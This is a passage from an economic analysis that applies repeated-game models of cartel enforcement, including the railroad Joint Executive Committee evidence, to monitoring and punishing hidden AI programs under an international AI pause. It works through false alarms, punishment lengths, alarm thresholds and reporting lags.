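| 0.02 | 0.06 | no length deters | n/a | n/a |

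In the last row, cheating raises the chance of an alarm so little that even a threat to race forever fails to deter it. Doubling the false-alarm rate to 0.04 while keeping q at 0.10 has the same effect.

### The Joint Executive Committee

The best-known test of Green and Porter's theory concerns the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried freight, mainly grain, from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when cartels were still legal in the United States. Ellison (2022) recounts in another lecture that the three original members hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to organize the cartel. Fink announced an official rate and had employees count the railcars leaving Chicago. The members therefore knew how much each of them carried, but not whether a rival was secretly charging less than the official rate. Green and Porter assume the reverse, that prices are visible and quantities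 hidden. The cartel's situation is closer to the setting that Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether the railroad cartel had switched between collusion and price wars, or whether changes in demand and cost alone could explain its prices. The data covered 328 weeks from 1880 to 1886 and included grain shipments, official rates, newspaper reports of price wars, and when the Great Lakes were open to ships. Ships carried grain more cheaply than the railroads but could not get through for several months in winter.

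Porter estimated two equations together. The first related demand for rail shipments to the rate and to whether the lakes were open. The second related the rate to the volume of shipments and to whether the cartel was cooperating. Porter could separate the two relationships because the opening of the lakes changed demand without directly changing how the railroads set rates, and a price war changed rates without directly changing demand.

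Using newspaper reports to date the price wars, Porter estimated that rates were about 46 percent higher in cooperative weeks. Porter also treated the dates as unknown and estimated which weeks looked like price wars. In that version, rates were about 72 percent higher in cooperative weeks, and about 28 percent of all weeks fell in price wars. It accounted for 86 percent of the variation, compared with 32 percent for the version based on newspaper reports. Porter rejected the hypothesis that the cartel had never switched between cooperation and price wars.

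Green and Porter's theory predicts switching between cooperation and price wars, but so does the older view that the cartel kept breaking down. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore tested whether price wars came in continuous stretches and whether they followed events that looked like cheating. He let the chance of cooperation in one week depend on what had happened the week before, and allowed unexpected changes in demand to persist from week to week.

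The price wars did come in continuous stretches. A cooperative week had about a 97 percent chance of leading to another, while a week of price war had about a 7 percent chance of leading to cooperation. These figures imply that wars lasted about 14 weeks on average, separated by about 38 weeks of cooperation.

Ellison also disagreed with Porter about how fully the railroads had colluded. On a scale from 0 (pricing at cost) to 1 (charging the monopoly price), *Dynamic Competition* (Ellison, 2022) gives Porter's estimate for cooperative periods as 0.336 and Ellison's as 0.85. Both figures assume that the railroads priced at cost during price wars. The difference comes from their estimates of demand. Porter estimated that a 1 percent rise in the rate reduced shipments by only 0.8 percent, which is puzzling because a cartel facing such unresponsive customers should have charged more. Ellison's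 figure was 1.8 percent, which fits a cartel already charging close to the monopoly price.

The evidence on what started the price wars is weaker. They were more likely after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, which is consistent with the theory. They were also more likely after an unexpected change in total demand. In his lecture slides, Ellison describes this change as a fall, but in the lecture itself he describes it as a rise. Both effects were only marginally significant, and the data covered only 8 to 11 wars.

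The estimated triggers were also too weak to deter cheating, since a railroad that undercut the others would have gained more from extra traffic than it lost from the slightly higher chance of a war. Fink may have been too hesitant to start wars, in which case the members had reason to cheat. Ellison found periods when demand was suspiciously high for the official rate, which suggests that they did. Ellison may also have missed a stronger trigger, or dated some wars too late because the data contain official rates instead of the rates shippers actually paid.

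Later work has looked for other explanations of the instability. *The JEC Revisited* attributes it partly to the railroads' heavy debts, noting that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, add expectations about the grain market, and errors in those expectations, to Porter's model. Levenstein, in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, used the records of a bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914 and found that information was a significant influence on the cartel's success, but so were its members' patience, beliefs, and ability to design rewards and punishments.

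The railroad evidence thus supports the claim that a cartel can survive repeated price wars and return to high prices. It gives much less support to the claim that the wars began without anyone having cheated. The second claim matters more for an AI agreement because it concerns how often parties would have to race even though none had defected.

### When a race cannot be called off

A serious objection to applying these models to AI is that a race is harder to reverse than a price war. Firms can end a price war by raising their prices again. In the railroad cartel's first price war, the rate fell from about 35 cents per hundred pounds to 16 within a week, and it later jumped back up. States that have raced for five years keep the capabilities they gained, so a second agreement might be worth less than the first or impossible to reach.

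The 21-quarter punishment looks particularly ill suited to a temporary pause. It would last longer than the five-year pause in Plan A, and the chance of at least one false alarm during those five years is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent.

If racing is irreversible in the model, so that any alarm starts a race that never ends, cheating is deterred by a wide margin because the cheater has more to lose. But the agreement then lasts only until the first alarm, and a complying party's expected total falls from 87.3 to 75.3. False alarms destroy about half of the agreement's value instead of a quarter. The agreement is still worth having, because permanent racing yields 50.

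That calculation is probably too favorable, because it treats a race as a steady loss of income and leaves out catastrophe. If a race begun by mistake raised the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 40 percent, as in Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of such a race would raise the overall risk to about 20 percent. Fear of that outcome would also make the threat to race less credible, especially after an ambiguous alarm.

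The parties could respond to suspected cheating partially or in stages. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, compares trigger strategies in cartels to mutual assured destruction, which is powerful in principle but can easily go horribly wrong. Trigger strategies can misfire even without noise. If one firm thinks the agreed minimum price is $100 and another thinks it is $101, the second will treat the first as a cheater and start a price war. Two governments with different ideas of what counts as suspicious computing activity could make the same mistake.

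Farrell thinks that firms more naturally respond in proportion, cutting their prices enough to win back some or all of their lost sales. Suppose three firms sell 990 units each, and one cuts its price enough to double its sales. If each rival responds strongly enough to regain all it lost, the price-cutter's extra sales fall by half. With 100 firms, the same response reduces them only from 990 to 980. By the same arithmetic, it would eliminate them entirely if there were only two firms, which sounds promising for an agreement between the United States and China. A firm can also respond this way without proof of cheating, because it reacts to lost sales whatever their cause. But a hidden AI program might cause its rivals no visible loss until it was well advanced, so they would not know how much to match.

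The parties could instead fix a partial response in advance, such as raising the cap on training runs after an alarm without abandoning it. The running example shows what this costs in deterrence. Cheating gains a party 1 and raises the probability of an alarm by 8 percentage points, so each alarm must cost it at least 1/(0.98 × 0.08), or about 12.8 times the quarterly benefit of compliance. Suppose a partial response imposes only some fraction of the quarterly loss from a full race, and that nobody cheats while it lasts. The required length is then:

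| Quarterly loss, as a share of the loss in a full race | Length needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21 quarters |
| 90% | 25 quarters |
| 75% | 36 quarters |
| 60% | 65 quarters |
| 50% | no length deters |

A milder response has to last disproportionately longer, because a would-be cheater gives little weight to distant losses. It also doesn't reduce the harm from false alarms, since each alarm must still lead to about the same total loss. Spreading out that loss would benefit the parties only if a full race did much more harm, relative to its intensity, than a milder one. This is plausible if the danger comes mainly from the fastest and least cautious development.

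A staged response could do better if its first stage produced new evidence. Suppose every alarm led to an inspection before anyone raced, and the inspection cleared half of the false alarms but no real hidden programs. If we ignore the inspection time, this would cut p to 0.01 and leave q at 0.10, so the parties would need only 15 quarters of racing after a confirmed alarm, and innocent parties would race half as often. An inspection that also cleared half of the real programs would lower q to 0.05 and raise the required punishment to 57 quarters.

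## The most cooperation that a noisy signal can support

In the last section's example, two parties race for 21 quarters after every bad reading, and false alarms destroy about a quarter of what the agreement gains over racing. Another rule might waste less, such as one that varies the length of the race with the strength of the evidence, but there are too many possible rules to compare one by one. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti avoided this problem for Green and Porter's cartel by searching over the payoffs that rules can deliver instead of over the rules themselves. Their *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990) extended the method to repeated games in general.

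### Today's action and a promised future

Payoffs are clearer as averages per quarter, which are totals multiplied by 1 − δ. At δ = 0.98, a total of 100 is an average of 2, and the 21-quarter scheme's total of 87.3 is an average of about 1.75.

Any equilibrium in which the parties respond only to public signals can be described by what each party does today and a promised value for each possible signal, meaning the average payoff a party can expect from then on. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, compares this to an employment contract in which a worker's bonus depends on results. But no court enforces these promised values, so each must itself be the payoff of an equilibrium that the parties would be willing to play.

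Write u(a) for a party's payoff today from the actions a, π(y | a) for the probability of signal y, and w(y) for the value promised after y. A payoff v splits in this way if, for each party,

v = (1 − δ)u(a) + δ Σ π(y | a) w(y),

and if no party can get more than v by changing its own action, so that

v ≥ (1 − δ)u(a′) + δ Σ π(y | a′) w(y)

for every a′ in which that party alone acts differently. The promises w(y) stay the same in the second line. Cheating changes only today's payoff and the odds of each signal.

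Take the monitor with p = 0.02 and q = 0.10, and let δ = 0.98. Suppose that both parties comply, and that the promised value is 1.75 after a good reading and 1.495 after a bad one. A complying party expects

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.98 × 1.75 + 0.02 × 1.495) = 1.75,

and a party that cheats for one quarter expects

0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.90 × 1.75 + 0.10 × 1.495) = 1.75.

Cheating does not pay, so the parties can get 1.75 today if they can credibly promise 1.75 and 1.495 for tomorrow.

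Let B(W) be the set of all payoffs that the parties can generate in this way with promises drawn from a set W. Abreu and colleagues call W self-generating if W ⊆ B(W), meaning that promises from W can generate every payoff in W. They proved that every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff. This is because each payoff in W splits into an action and promises that are also in W. Those promises split in the same way, and continuing like this produces a complete plan of play in which nobody ever gains by cheating. The set has to be bounded because the parties could otherwise justify any payoff today by promising slightly more tomorrow, and more again the day after, without ever delivering it.

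Levin illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are each 1 lower than in the running example. Using the running example's payoffs, suppose the parties see every breach and W contains only the values 1 and 2. The parties can generate 1 by both racing, with 1 promised whatever happens. They can generate 2 by both complying, with 2 promised if nobody cheats and 1 otherwise, as long as 2 ≥ (1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1. This holds when δ is at least 1/2, the critical value for the grim trigger.

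The method relies on public signals, because parties who all see the same reading agree on which promise is now in force. If each sees something different, they may disagree about what comes next, and the game loses its step-by-step structure (Wolitzky 2024, *Lectures 5—6*).

### Finding every attainable payoff

The set of all equilibrium payoffs, E, is the largest bounded self-generating set, and it satisfies E = B(E). One can find E by starting with a set that is certainly too large and applying B repeatedly. Each round discards payoffs that the parties could generate only with promises already ruled out, and E consists of the payoffs that survive every round.

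The procedure is easy to follow if both parties always act alike and can use a public lottery, such as a jointly observed coin toss, to choose between two futures. The attainable payoffs then form an interval, which in the running example lies between 1, the payoff from racing, and 2, the payoff when both comply. If x is the highest future payoff the parties can still promise, the highest payoff they can generate today with the same monitor is 0.035 + 0.98x. Applying this formula repeatedly from x = 2 gives 1.995 after one round, 1.84 after 50 and 1.78 after 100, and the result converges to 1.75. The parties can therefore attain any payoff from 1 to 1.75 by acting alike, but none higher.

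The 21-quarter race is therefore close to the best possible rule, and it falls slightly short only because the exact length needed is 20.6 quarters.

### Why the extremes are enough

The value of 1.495 promised after a bad reading lies between the best and worst values. The parties can deliver it by racing for 20.6 quarters, or by holding a lottery that starts a permanent race with probability 34 percent and otherwise returns them to full compliance. Both methods give the same expected payoff, so the parties never need to promise any value other than the best or the worst. Abreu and colleagues call this the bang-bang property.

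With more than two readings, the property also shows which ones should trigger punishment. Suppose an inspectorate issues a green, amber or red reading each quarter. When everyone complies, red appears in 1 percent of quarters and amber in 5 percent. When one party cheats, red appears in 8 percent and amber in 10 percent. If only red triggers punishment, each punishment has to lower a party's payoff by 14.3 times the one-quarter gain from cheating. If amber triggers the same punishment, the loss can fall to 8.3 times that gain, but compliant parties are punished six times as often. Their average payoff is 1.86 if only red triggers punishment and 1.50 if amber does too.

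The parties should therefore attach as much of the penalty as possible to the reading that most strongly indicates cheating. They should punish the next strongest indicator only if the worst possible future after that first reading is not enough to deter cheating. In this model, a mild response to weak evidence wastes more value than a severe response to strong evidence.

The same reasoning explains how Abreu and colleagues improved on Green and Porter's cartel. Porter found that, among rules with a single trigger price and price wars of fixed length, a permanent war is often best, according to *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), which draws on a 1992 account by David Pearce. Abreu and colleagues allowed any rule that treats the firms alike, and found that the best one needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. The firms produce the lower output until the price suggests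 cheating. They then produce the higher output until the price leaves the second set, when they return to the lower output.

The second output can exceed what the firms would produce without an agreement, which makes the price war more damaging than any in Green and Porter's model. Firms take part because cooperation resumes only after evidence that they are producing as much as the rule requires. A more damaging war also lets the cartel start wars only at the prices that point most strongly to cheating.

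Parties to an AI agreement may not have this option, because nothing in the running example can reduce a party's payoff below the 1 it gets by racing.

### The price of false alarms

The limit of 1.75 follows from a short calculation. Let D be what an alarm costs each party, discounted to the quarter in which it occurs. Cheating gains b − c and raises the probability of an alarm by q − p, so deterrence requires

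(q − p)D ≥ b − c.

The smallest sufficient penalty is D = (b − c)/(q − p). A party that complies still faces this penalty with probability p every quarter, so complying is worth c − pD instead of c. Substituting for D gives the best average payoff when punishments fall on all parties alike:

best payoff = c − p(b − c)/(q − p) = c − (b − c)/(q/p − 1).

With p = 0.02 and q = 0.10, D is 1/0.08, or 12.5, and each complying party loses 0.02 × 12.5 = 0.25 a quarter to false alarms.

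Apart from the payoffs, the final formula depends only on the likelihood ratio q/p. In the running example, a monitor with a ratio of 50 supports a payoff of 2 − 1/49, or 1.98, and a ratio of 5 supports 1.75. If an alarm is only twice as likely when someone cheats, the ratio is 2 and the payoff is 2 − 1/1, or 1. This is no better than an open race, so an agreement that relied on this alarm alone would gain nothing.

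A larger temptation to defect requires a better monitor, because cooperation is worth something only if q/p exceeds (b − r)/(c − r). This threshold is 2 when b = 3, 4 when b = 5, 10 when b = 11 and 100 when b = 101. Governments that expect a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would therefore need a monitor that almost never raises a false alarm.

The best payoff does not depend on r, the payoff from racing. If r fell from 1 to 0, the parties could make each race shorter, but deterring cheating would still require the same expected loss, and a monitor with a ratio of 5 would still support a payoff of 1.75. Making races worse therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce but does not raise the best payoff, unless the parties use the harsher threat to set an alarm that requires stronger evidence of cheating.

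Levin explains why no public rule can recover the full payoff of 2. If the parties averaged 2, they would have to get 2 after every signal, since no later payoff could make up for a shortfall. A bad reading would then have no consequences, and each party would cheat. The argument applies whenever every reading that cheating can produce can also occur without cheating.

Gan's model of an AI pause omits this loss because it treats monitoring findings as truthful. It does include the resources that monitoring uses, and an agreement can be supported only if the monitoring needed for deterrence uses no more than either country gains from cooperating. False alarms would reduce that gain, and therefore the resources countries could devote to monitoring. They would also give countries a reason to spend resources on accuracy. In the running example, raising the likelihood ratio from 5 to 50 is worth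 0.23 per quarter to each party, nearly 25% of the total benefit of compliance over racing.

### What patience can and cannot do

The formula assumes that the parties care enough about the future for a race to cost them D. The harshest punishment, a permanent race, costs δ(v − r)/(1 − δ), where v is the best payoff. For the monitor with p = 0.02 and q = 0.10, this must be at least 12.5 when v is 1.75, so

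0.75δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12.5, or δ ≥ 0.943.

If the quarterly discount factor δ is below about 0.943, this monitor cannot support any cooperation through punishments that fall on both parties. That threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 23 percent a year. Ordinary impatience of 5 percent a year would meet it easily, but δ also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. If the agreement is expected to last five more years, δ falls to 0.939, just too low to sustain cooperation.

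Once δ passes the minimum, further patience does not change the best payoff. A more patient party is more deterred by a race of a given length, so the parties can make the race shorter. But the expected loss needed to offset the gain from cheating stays the same, and innocent parties still bear it after a false alarm. The table shows this for the same monitor. Where a race length includes a fraction of a quarter, a lottery decides whether the race lasts one more quarter.

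| Quarterly δ | Racing after each alarm under the best rule | Average payoff under the best rule | Average payoff if every alarm starts a permanent race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | no length deters | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 40.9 quarters | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| 0.98 | 20.6 quarters | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| 0.99 | 18.3 quarters | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| 0.999 | 16.8 quarters | 1.75 | 1.05 |

The last column describes the grim trigger, which gets worse as the parties become more patient. A permanent race will eventually start by accident, and patient parties give more weight to the time after it does. Wolitzky shows that the average payoff under such a rule falls to the racing payoff as δ approaches 1. The parties can prevent this by ignoring a share of the alarms, chosen by lottery. They would ignore 66 percent at δ = 0.98 and 83 percent at δ = 0.99.

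Parties that are patient enough can overcome any fixed detection lag, but patience cannot eliminate the loss from a poor likelihood ratio. They can reduce that loss only by improving the signal, aiming punishments at the party that cheated, or, in some cases, pooling signals over time before acting on them.

Patience can make up for weak monitoring in another respect. In Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 8*, a more general limit covers every equilibrium, including those with private signals and with punishments aimed at one party. It comes from work by Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky, and in outline it is

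gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

The variance is that of the payoffs a party receives when everyone follows the rule. Detectability measures how far cheating shifts the probabilities of the signals, and for a given p it grows with the square of q − p. If q fell from 0.10 to 0.04 with p still at 0.02, q − p would be a quarter as large and detectability one sixteenth as large. The parties would then need δ/(1 − δ) to be 16 times as large to keep the same limit, so whether any cooperation is possible can depend on how patient they are.

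### More informative signals

A better monitor should support more cooperation, but "better" needs a definition when one monitor misses fewer programs and another raises fewer false alarms. *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori 1992) uses a definition from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first, without knowing what the players had done. The second signal is then called a garbling of the first.

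Kandori proved that the set of equilibrium payoffs expands or stays the same when the signal becomes more informative in this sense. If public lotteries are available, parties with the clearer signal can add the noise themselves and follow any rule that worked with the noisy one, so they can attain every payoff they could before. They can often do better by leaving the noise out. *Information in Repeated Games* (2005) notes that in Green and Porter's cartel, steadier demand raises the best symmetric payoff and lowers the worst one, which strengthens the threat of punishment.

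For patient parties, spurious alarms are much more harmful than lost ones. Suppose an inspectorate using the monitor with p = 0.02 and q = 0.10 loses a fifth of its bad readings through clerical error. Both rates fall by a fifth, to 0.016 and 0.08, so their ratio remains 5. The best payoff stays at 1.75, though the parties now need a δ of at least 0.954. If the inspectorate instead misreports 2 percent of its good readings as bad, the false-alarm rate nearly doubles to 0.040, while the detection rate rises only to 0.118. The ratio drops to 3.0, the best payoff falls to 1.49, and the minimum δ rises to 0.963.

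Many pairs of monitors cannot be ranked in Blackwell's sense. One example is the original monitor and surprise inspections held in a randomly chosen tenth of all quarters. An inspection raises an alarm 1 percent of the time if everyone complies and 50 percent of the time if someone is cheating, so over all quarters p is 0.001 and q is 0.05. The inspections catch a cheater half as often as the original monitor, so neither signal is a garbled version of the other. But the inspections' ratio of q to p, which is 50, supports a payoff of 1.98 for parties with a δ of at least 0.954. Parties with a δ from 0.943 up to that threshold can sustain cooperation only under the original monitor.

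Kim and Obara (2023) prove in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* that very patient players can do at least as well with a rare signal as with one that arrives every period, provided the rare signal is more informative when it arrives. The players can ignore the periods without a signal and rely on stronger punishment when one arrives.

Kandori's result concerns games that are the same every period, which may limit how well it applies to AI. Kim and Obara note that it can fail when the situation changes over time and players have a fixed discount factor, although they recover a version of it for very patient players. They also cite a model by Sugaya and Wolitzky in which firms see private signals while demand fluctuates, and greater transparency can hinder collusion. In another model they cite, by Kloosterman, better forecasts of the next period's conditions can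 reduce what players can sustain. A forecast of the next AI breakthrough might have this effect if each party could use it to work out when it would gain most from cheating. More accurate evidence about hidden programs would not carry that risk.

### Where to set the alarm

Most evidence of a hidden program would vary in strength, so someone has to decide how much is enough to raise an alarm. Suppose an inspectorate combines each quarter's evidence into a score. When everyone complies, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a hidden program raises the average by one standard deviation. The table shows the results for different alarm thresholds, measured in standard deviations above the compliant average.

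| Threshold | False-alarm rate p | Detection rate q | q/p | Best average payoff | Lowest δ that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.7 | 1 (racing) | n/a |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 1.54 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 7.0 | 1.83 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 0.067 | 10.8 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 16.9 | 1.94 | 0.98 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises the chance of detecting a hidden program in a given quarter from 16 to 50 percent. But it also makes false alarms seven times as common, so the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate falls by more than half, and the best payoff drops from 1.83 to 1.54. At a threshold of 0, the alarm has an 84 percent chance of detecting cheating each quarter but supports no cooperation, so a government that demanded the highest possible detection rate would make the agreement worse.

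Impatient parties may still need a fairly sensitive alarm. At δ = 0.87, a threshold of 1 deters cheating, but a threshold of 2 catches it so rarely that even the threat of a permanent race doesn't deter it. The best threshold is the highest one at which that threat still deters cheating. At δ = 0.98, it is just under 3, and every alarm starts a permanent race.

This makes the irreversibility of a race less damaging than it appeared in the last section. If the parties can raise the threshold to just under 3, a false alarm occurs about once in 180 years and the payoff is 1.94, compared with 1.51 when p is 0.02. But a hidden program would then escape detection for nearly 11 years on average. The threat of a permanent race still deters it in this model, but only because a program in the model cannot win before it is detected.

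The advice to use very strict alarms also relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make extreme scores almost impossible when everyone complies. Real monitors make errors that no threshold removes. For example, an informant may fabricate evidence, or an analyst may misread a satellite image. Suppose such errors add 0.005 to both p and q at every threshold. The best payoff is then 1.80 at a threshold of 2 and 1.82 at 2.5, but only 1.70 at 3, because most of the remaining false alarms come from these errors. The ratio peaks at a threshold of about 2.4. Beyond that point, the parties would gain more from a second, independent check on each alarm than from raising the threshold.

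## When slower reporting helps cooperation and when it harms it

Parties can also reduce false alarms by judging several readings together, which requires someone to hold back the early ones. This delay can make the agreement worth more when signals are noisy, but with accurate signals it would only weaken deterrence, since a cheater would collect b for longer.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish three changes that all seem likely to help enforcement: the parties care more about the future, commit to each action for a shorter time, or receive accumulated information sooner. Under perfect monitoring the three are equivalent, because each raises the discount factor. When monitoring is noisy, caring more about the future still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder for patient parties, because they then decide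 more often, with less evidence each time.

The benefit of waiting comes only from a reporting lag, the time between a monitor getting a reading and the parties seeing it. A detection lag, the time from the start of a hidden program to its discovery, can have other causes. For example, if a program leaves no traces in its first year, waiting out that year gives the parties no more evidence about it.

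### Two quarters at a time

Take the monitor with p = 0.02 and q = 0.10. Suppose that the inspectorate releases its readings two at a time, and that the parties race only if both are bad. When everyone complies, this happens with probability p² = 0.0004. A party that cheats in one of the two quarters raises the probability to pq = 0.002. If we ignore discounting within the review, deterrence requires

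(pq − p²)D ≥ b − c, or D ≥ 1/0.0016 = 625.

A complying party's expected loss is 0.0004 × 625, or 0.25. It lost the same amount every quarter when the parties acted on every reading, but now loses it only once every two quarters. The best average payoff therefore rises from 1.75 to 1.875.

Two bad readings are no stronger evidence of cheating in a particular quarter than one, since pq/p² is still 5. The parties gain because a single threat now deters cheating in both quarters. If they reviewed n quarters together and raced only when every reading was bad, the loss per quarter would be 0.25/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

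The scheme works only if the parties choose what to do in the second quarter before they see the first reading. That reading is good 98 percent of the time when everyone complies, and a party that saw a good first reading could cheat in the second quarter with no risk of starting a race.

The main drawback is the size of the punishment, which rises from 12.5 to 625 times the quarterly benefit of compliance. Even a permanent race costs that much only if δ is at least 0.9986 per quarter. Parties with no impatience at all would have to expect their relationship to last about 180 years. Less demanding rules need smaller penalties, but these are still large:

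| Release of readings | The parties race if | Penalty needed | Best average payoff | Lowest quarterly δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | the reading is bad | 12.5 | 1.75 | 0.943 |
| Every two quarters | both are bad | 625 | 1.875 | 0.9986 |
| Every four quarters | at least two are bad | 217 | 1.87 | 0.996 |
| Every four quarters | at least three are bad | 10,629 | 1.92 | 0.9999 |

The yearly review that requires two bad readings gives almost the same payoff as the half-yearly one, with about a third of the penalty. But it works only if the parties' impatience and fear of collapse together add up to no more than 1.6 percent a year. With this monitor, governments that expect an agreement to last a decade or two would do better to act on each alarm as it comes.

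Pooling is also pointless for evidence that has no innocent explanation. If inspectors find an undeclared data center training a frontier model, the finding is not a false alarm, so delaying the report only gives the cheater more time. All these calculations assume that a program cannot reach breakout while the inspectorate is waiting to report.

### Alarms and all-clear certificates

The harm from fast reactions depends on what kind of event the monitor reports. Pearce and colleagues compared two kinds of signals, which economists call bad news and good news. Bad news, such as an alarm about unexplained electricity use, arrives mostly when someone cheats. Good news, such as a certificate that inspectors issue after accounting for every chip in a facility, arrives mostly when everyone complies.

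Suppose the parties reconsider their policy every week instead of every quarter. With alarms, p and q both fall to about a thirteenth of their quarterly values. Their ratio stays at 5, and the best payoff stays at 1.75.

Certificates are different, because the parties can punish only their absence. Suppose certificates arrive at random times, averaging four a quarter when everyone complies and one a quarter when someone cheats. A whole quarter passes without a certificate 1.8 percent of the time under compliance and 37 percent of the time under cheating. An empty quarter is therefore about 20 times as likely under cheating, which supports a payoff of 1.95 if each party's conduct is fixed for the quarter. A week passes without a certificate 74 percent of the time under compliance and 93 percent under cheating, so an empty week is only 1.26 times as likely under cheating. The running example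 requires a ratio of 2, so parties who reacted to each week's certificates could not sustain any cooperation, however patient they were.

The inspectorate could make the scheme work by keeping its certificates secret until the end of each quarter. If the parties then raced only after a quarter with no certificates, the best payoff would be 1.70, even if a party could run a hidden program for a single week. Without this secrecy, a party would know when it had earned its certificate and could cheat for the rest of the quarter. An inspectorate that produced both alarms and certificates would therefore have reason to send alarms promptly and publish certificates on a schedule.

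### Fast reactions to weak evidence

Much of the evidence about a hidden program would accumulate gradually, with no single event as an alarm or a certificate. Sannikov and Skrzypacz study this case in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, using a two-firm market like Green and Porter's, but with a price that varies continuously at random. They prove that as the firms can adjust their output more and more often, the highest profit they can sustain falls to the competitive level.

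This happens because false alarms per decision fall more slowly than the time between decisions. If that time falls by a factor of 100, a firm gains only a hundredth as much by cheating until the next decision, so the threat of a price war has only a hundredth as much gain to outweigh. But the firms must judge each other on a much noisier average price. A test just strict enough to deter cheating produces about a tenth as many false alarms per decision, and so about ten times as many per year. As the time between decisions keeps shrinking, the price wars eventually wipe out the firms' gains from colluding.

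In one of their numerical examples, the interest rate is 10 percent a year and perfect collusion would raise each firm's profit 12.5 percent above the competitive level. Firms that can change their output 100 times a year can raise profit at most 1.5 percent above that level. Firms that can change output only rarely also do badly, because a cheater keeps its gains for longer before the other firm responds. The best interval for collusion lies in between.

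The inspectorate's score from the last section shows the same effect. A hidden program raises the quarterly score by one standard deviation. The program's effect on the evidence grows in proportion to time, while random variation grows only with the square root of time, so it raises a monthly score by only 0.58 standard deviations and a weekly score by 0.28. The table gives the best payoff for each reporting interval at δ = 0.98 per quarter, using the best alarm threshold for that interval.

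| How often the parties see a score and can change course | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| Every quarter | 1.94 |
| Every month | 1.77 |
| Every two weeks | 1.52 |
| Every week | 1 (racing) |

The total evidence is the same in every row. If the inspectorate withheld the weekly scores and published only a quarterly total, the best payoff would be about 1.65, even though each party could still start or stop cheating in any week. A reporting lag therefore recovers most of the payoff lost to faster reactions. The gap between 1.65 and 1.94 remains because cheating for only one week barely changes the quarterly total.

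The producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, changed their cartel along these lines. After failing to hold to a target price, they had their trade association collect output figures from each company every month, and any company that had sold more than its allotment had to buy from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that the monthly figures both aggregated information over time and showed which company had cheated, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the aggregation alone contributed.

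A reporting lag is hard to maintain if the parties can gather the information themselves. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that firms would choose a moderate interval between looks at prices if each could see what interval the other had chosen. If they could choose in secret, each would want to see prices as often as possible, because it could then cheat when recent prices made a price war unlikely and hold back when they made one likely. Both firms would do this, and collusion would fail. Governments have intelligence services and might have informants inside a joint inspectorate. A government that learned the interim scores early would be tempted to time its cheating in the same way, so the inspectorate would need to protect its unpublished readings from its own members.

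The impossibility result probably overstates the danger for an AI agreement. It applies to cheaters who can adjust almost continuously, but a hidden program that stopped and started every week would accomplish little. A government that has to commit staff and chips for months at a time is closer to the first row of the table than to the last. The result is more relevant to how the other side reacts. Leaders who received a stream of weak indicators might feel pressure to respond to each one, and a rule that allowed them to act only after a scheduled review would relieve some of that pressure.

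### Patience and precision together

Speed alone does not always make cooperation impossible under continuous noise, though Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result might suggest that it does. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2023), which derived the last section's limit based on detectability, shows that cooperation depends on the ratio of detectability to the discount rate per period, 1 − δ. If the ratio is very small, no equilibrium can do much better than play in a one-shot game. If it is large, and the parties receive a separate public signal about each player that is not too rare, they can sustain almost any outcome that improves on racing.

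Dividing each quarter into shorter periods leaves this ratio roughly unchanged. A period half as long contains half as much evidence, but the parties also discount the next period half as much. Sufficiently patient parties can therefore cooperate however often they act, if there is a separate signal of each party's conduct. Collusion fails in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market partly because the price depends only on total output, so the firms cannot tell which of them cheated and have to punish both.

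Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the limit with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are each 1 lower than in the running example. A separate signal about each player is correct with probability π. Converted to the running example's payoffs, the parties' average cannot exceed the larger of 1.5 and

2 − (1/5) × [(1 − δ)/δ] × [π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)²].

At δ = 0.98, this ceiling is 1.98 if the signals are right 60 percent of the time, 1.90 at 55 percent, and 1.5 at 51 percent. The 1.90 ceiling is surprisingly high, because a signal that is right 55 percent of the time is only 1.2 times as likely to be bad under cheating as under compliance, and it would support no cooperation at all if punishments fell on both parties alike. The parties may not be able to reach these ceilings.

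Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the limit holds for any distribution of signals by considering a version of the game in which the players see no signals. A neutral mediator sees them all and privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator can support every outcome that the players could sustain if they saw the same signals themselves. An inspectorate that withholds its readings is a partial version of this mediator. It can use weak evidence more efficiently by choosing when to release it, but no release schedule can support more cooperation than the evidence and the parties' patience allow.

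### Lags that nobody can predict

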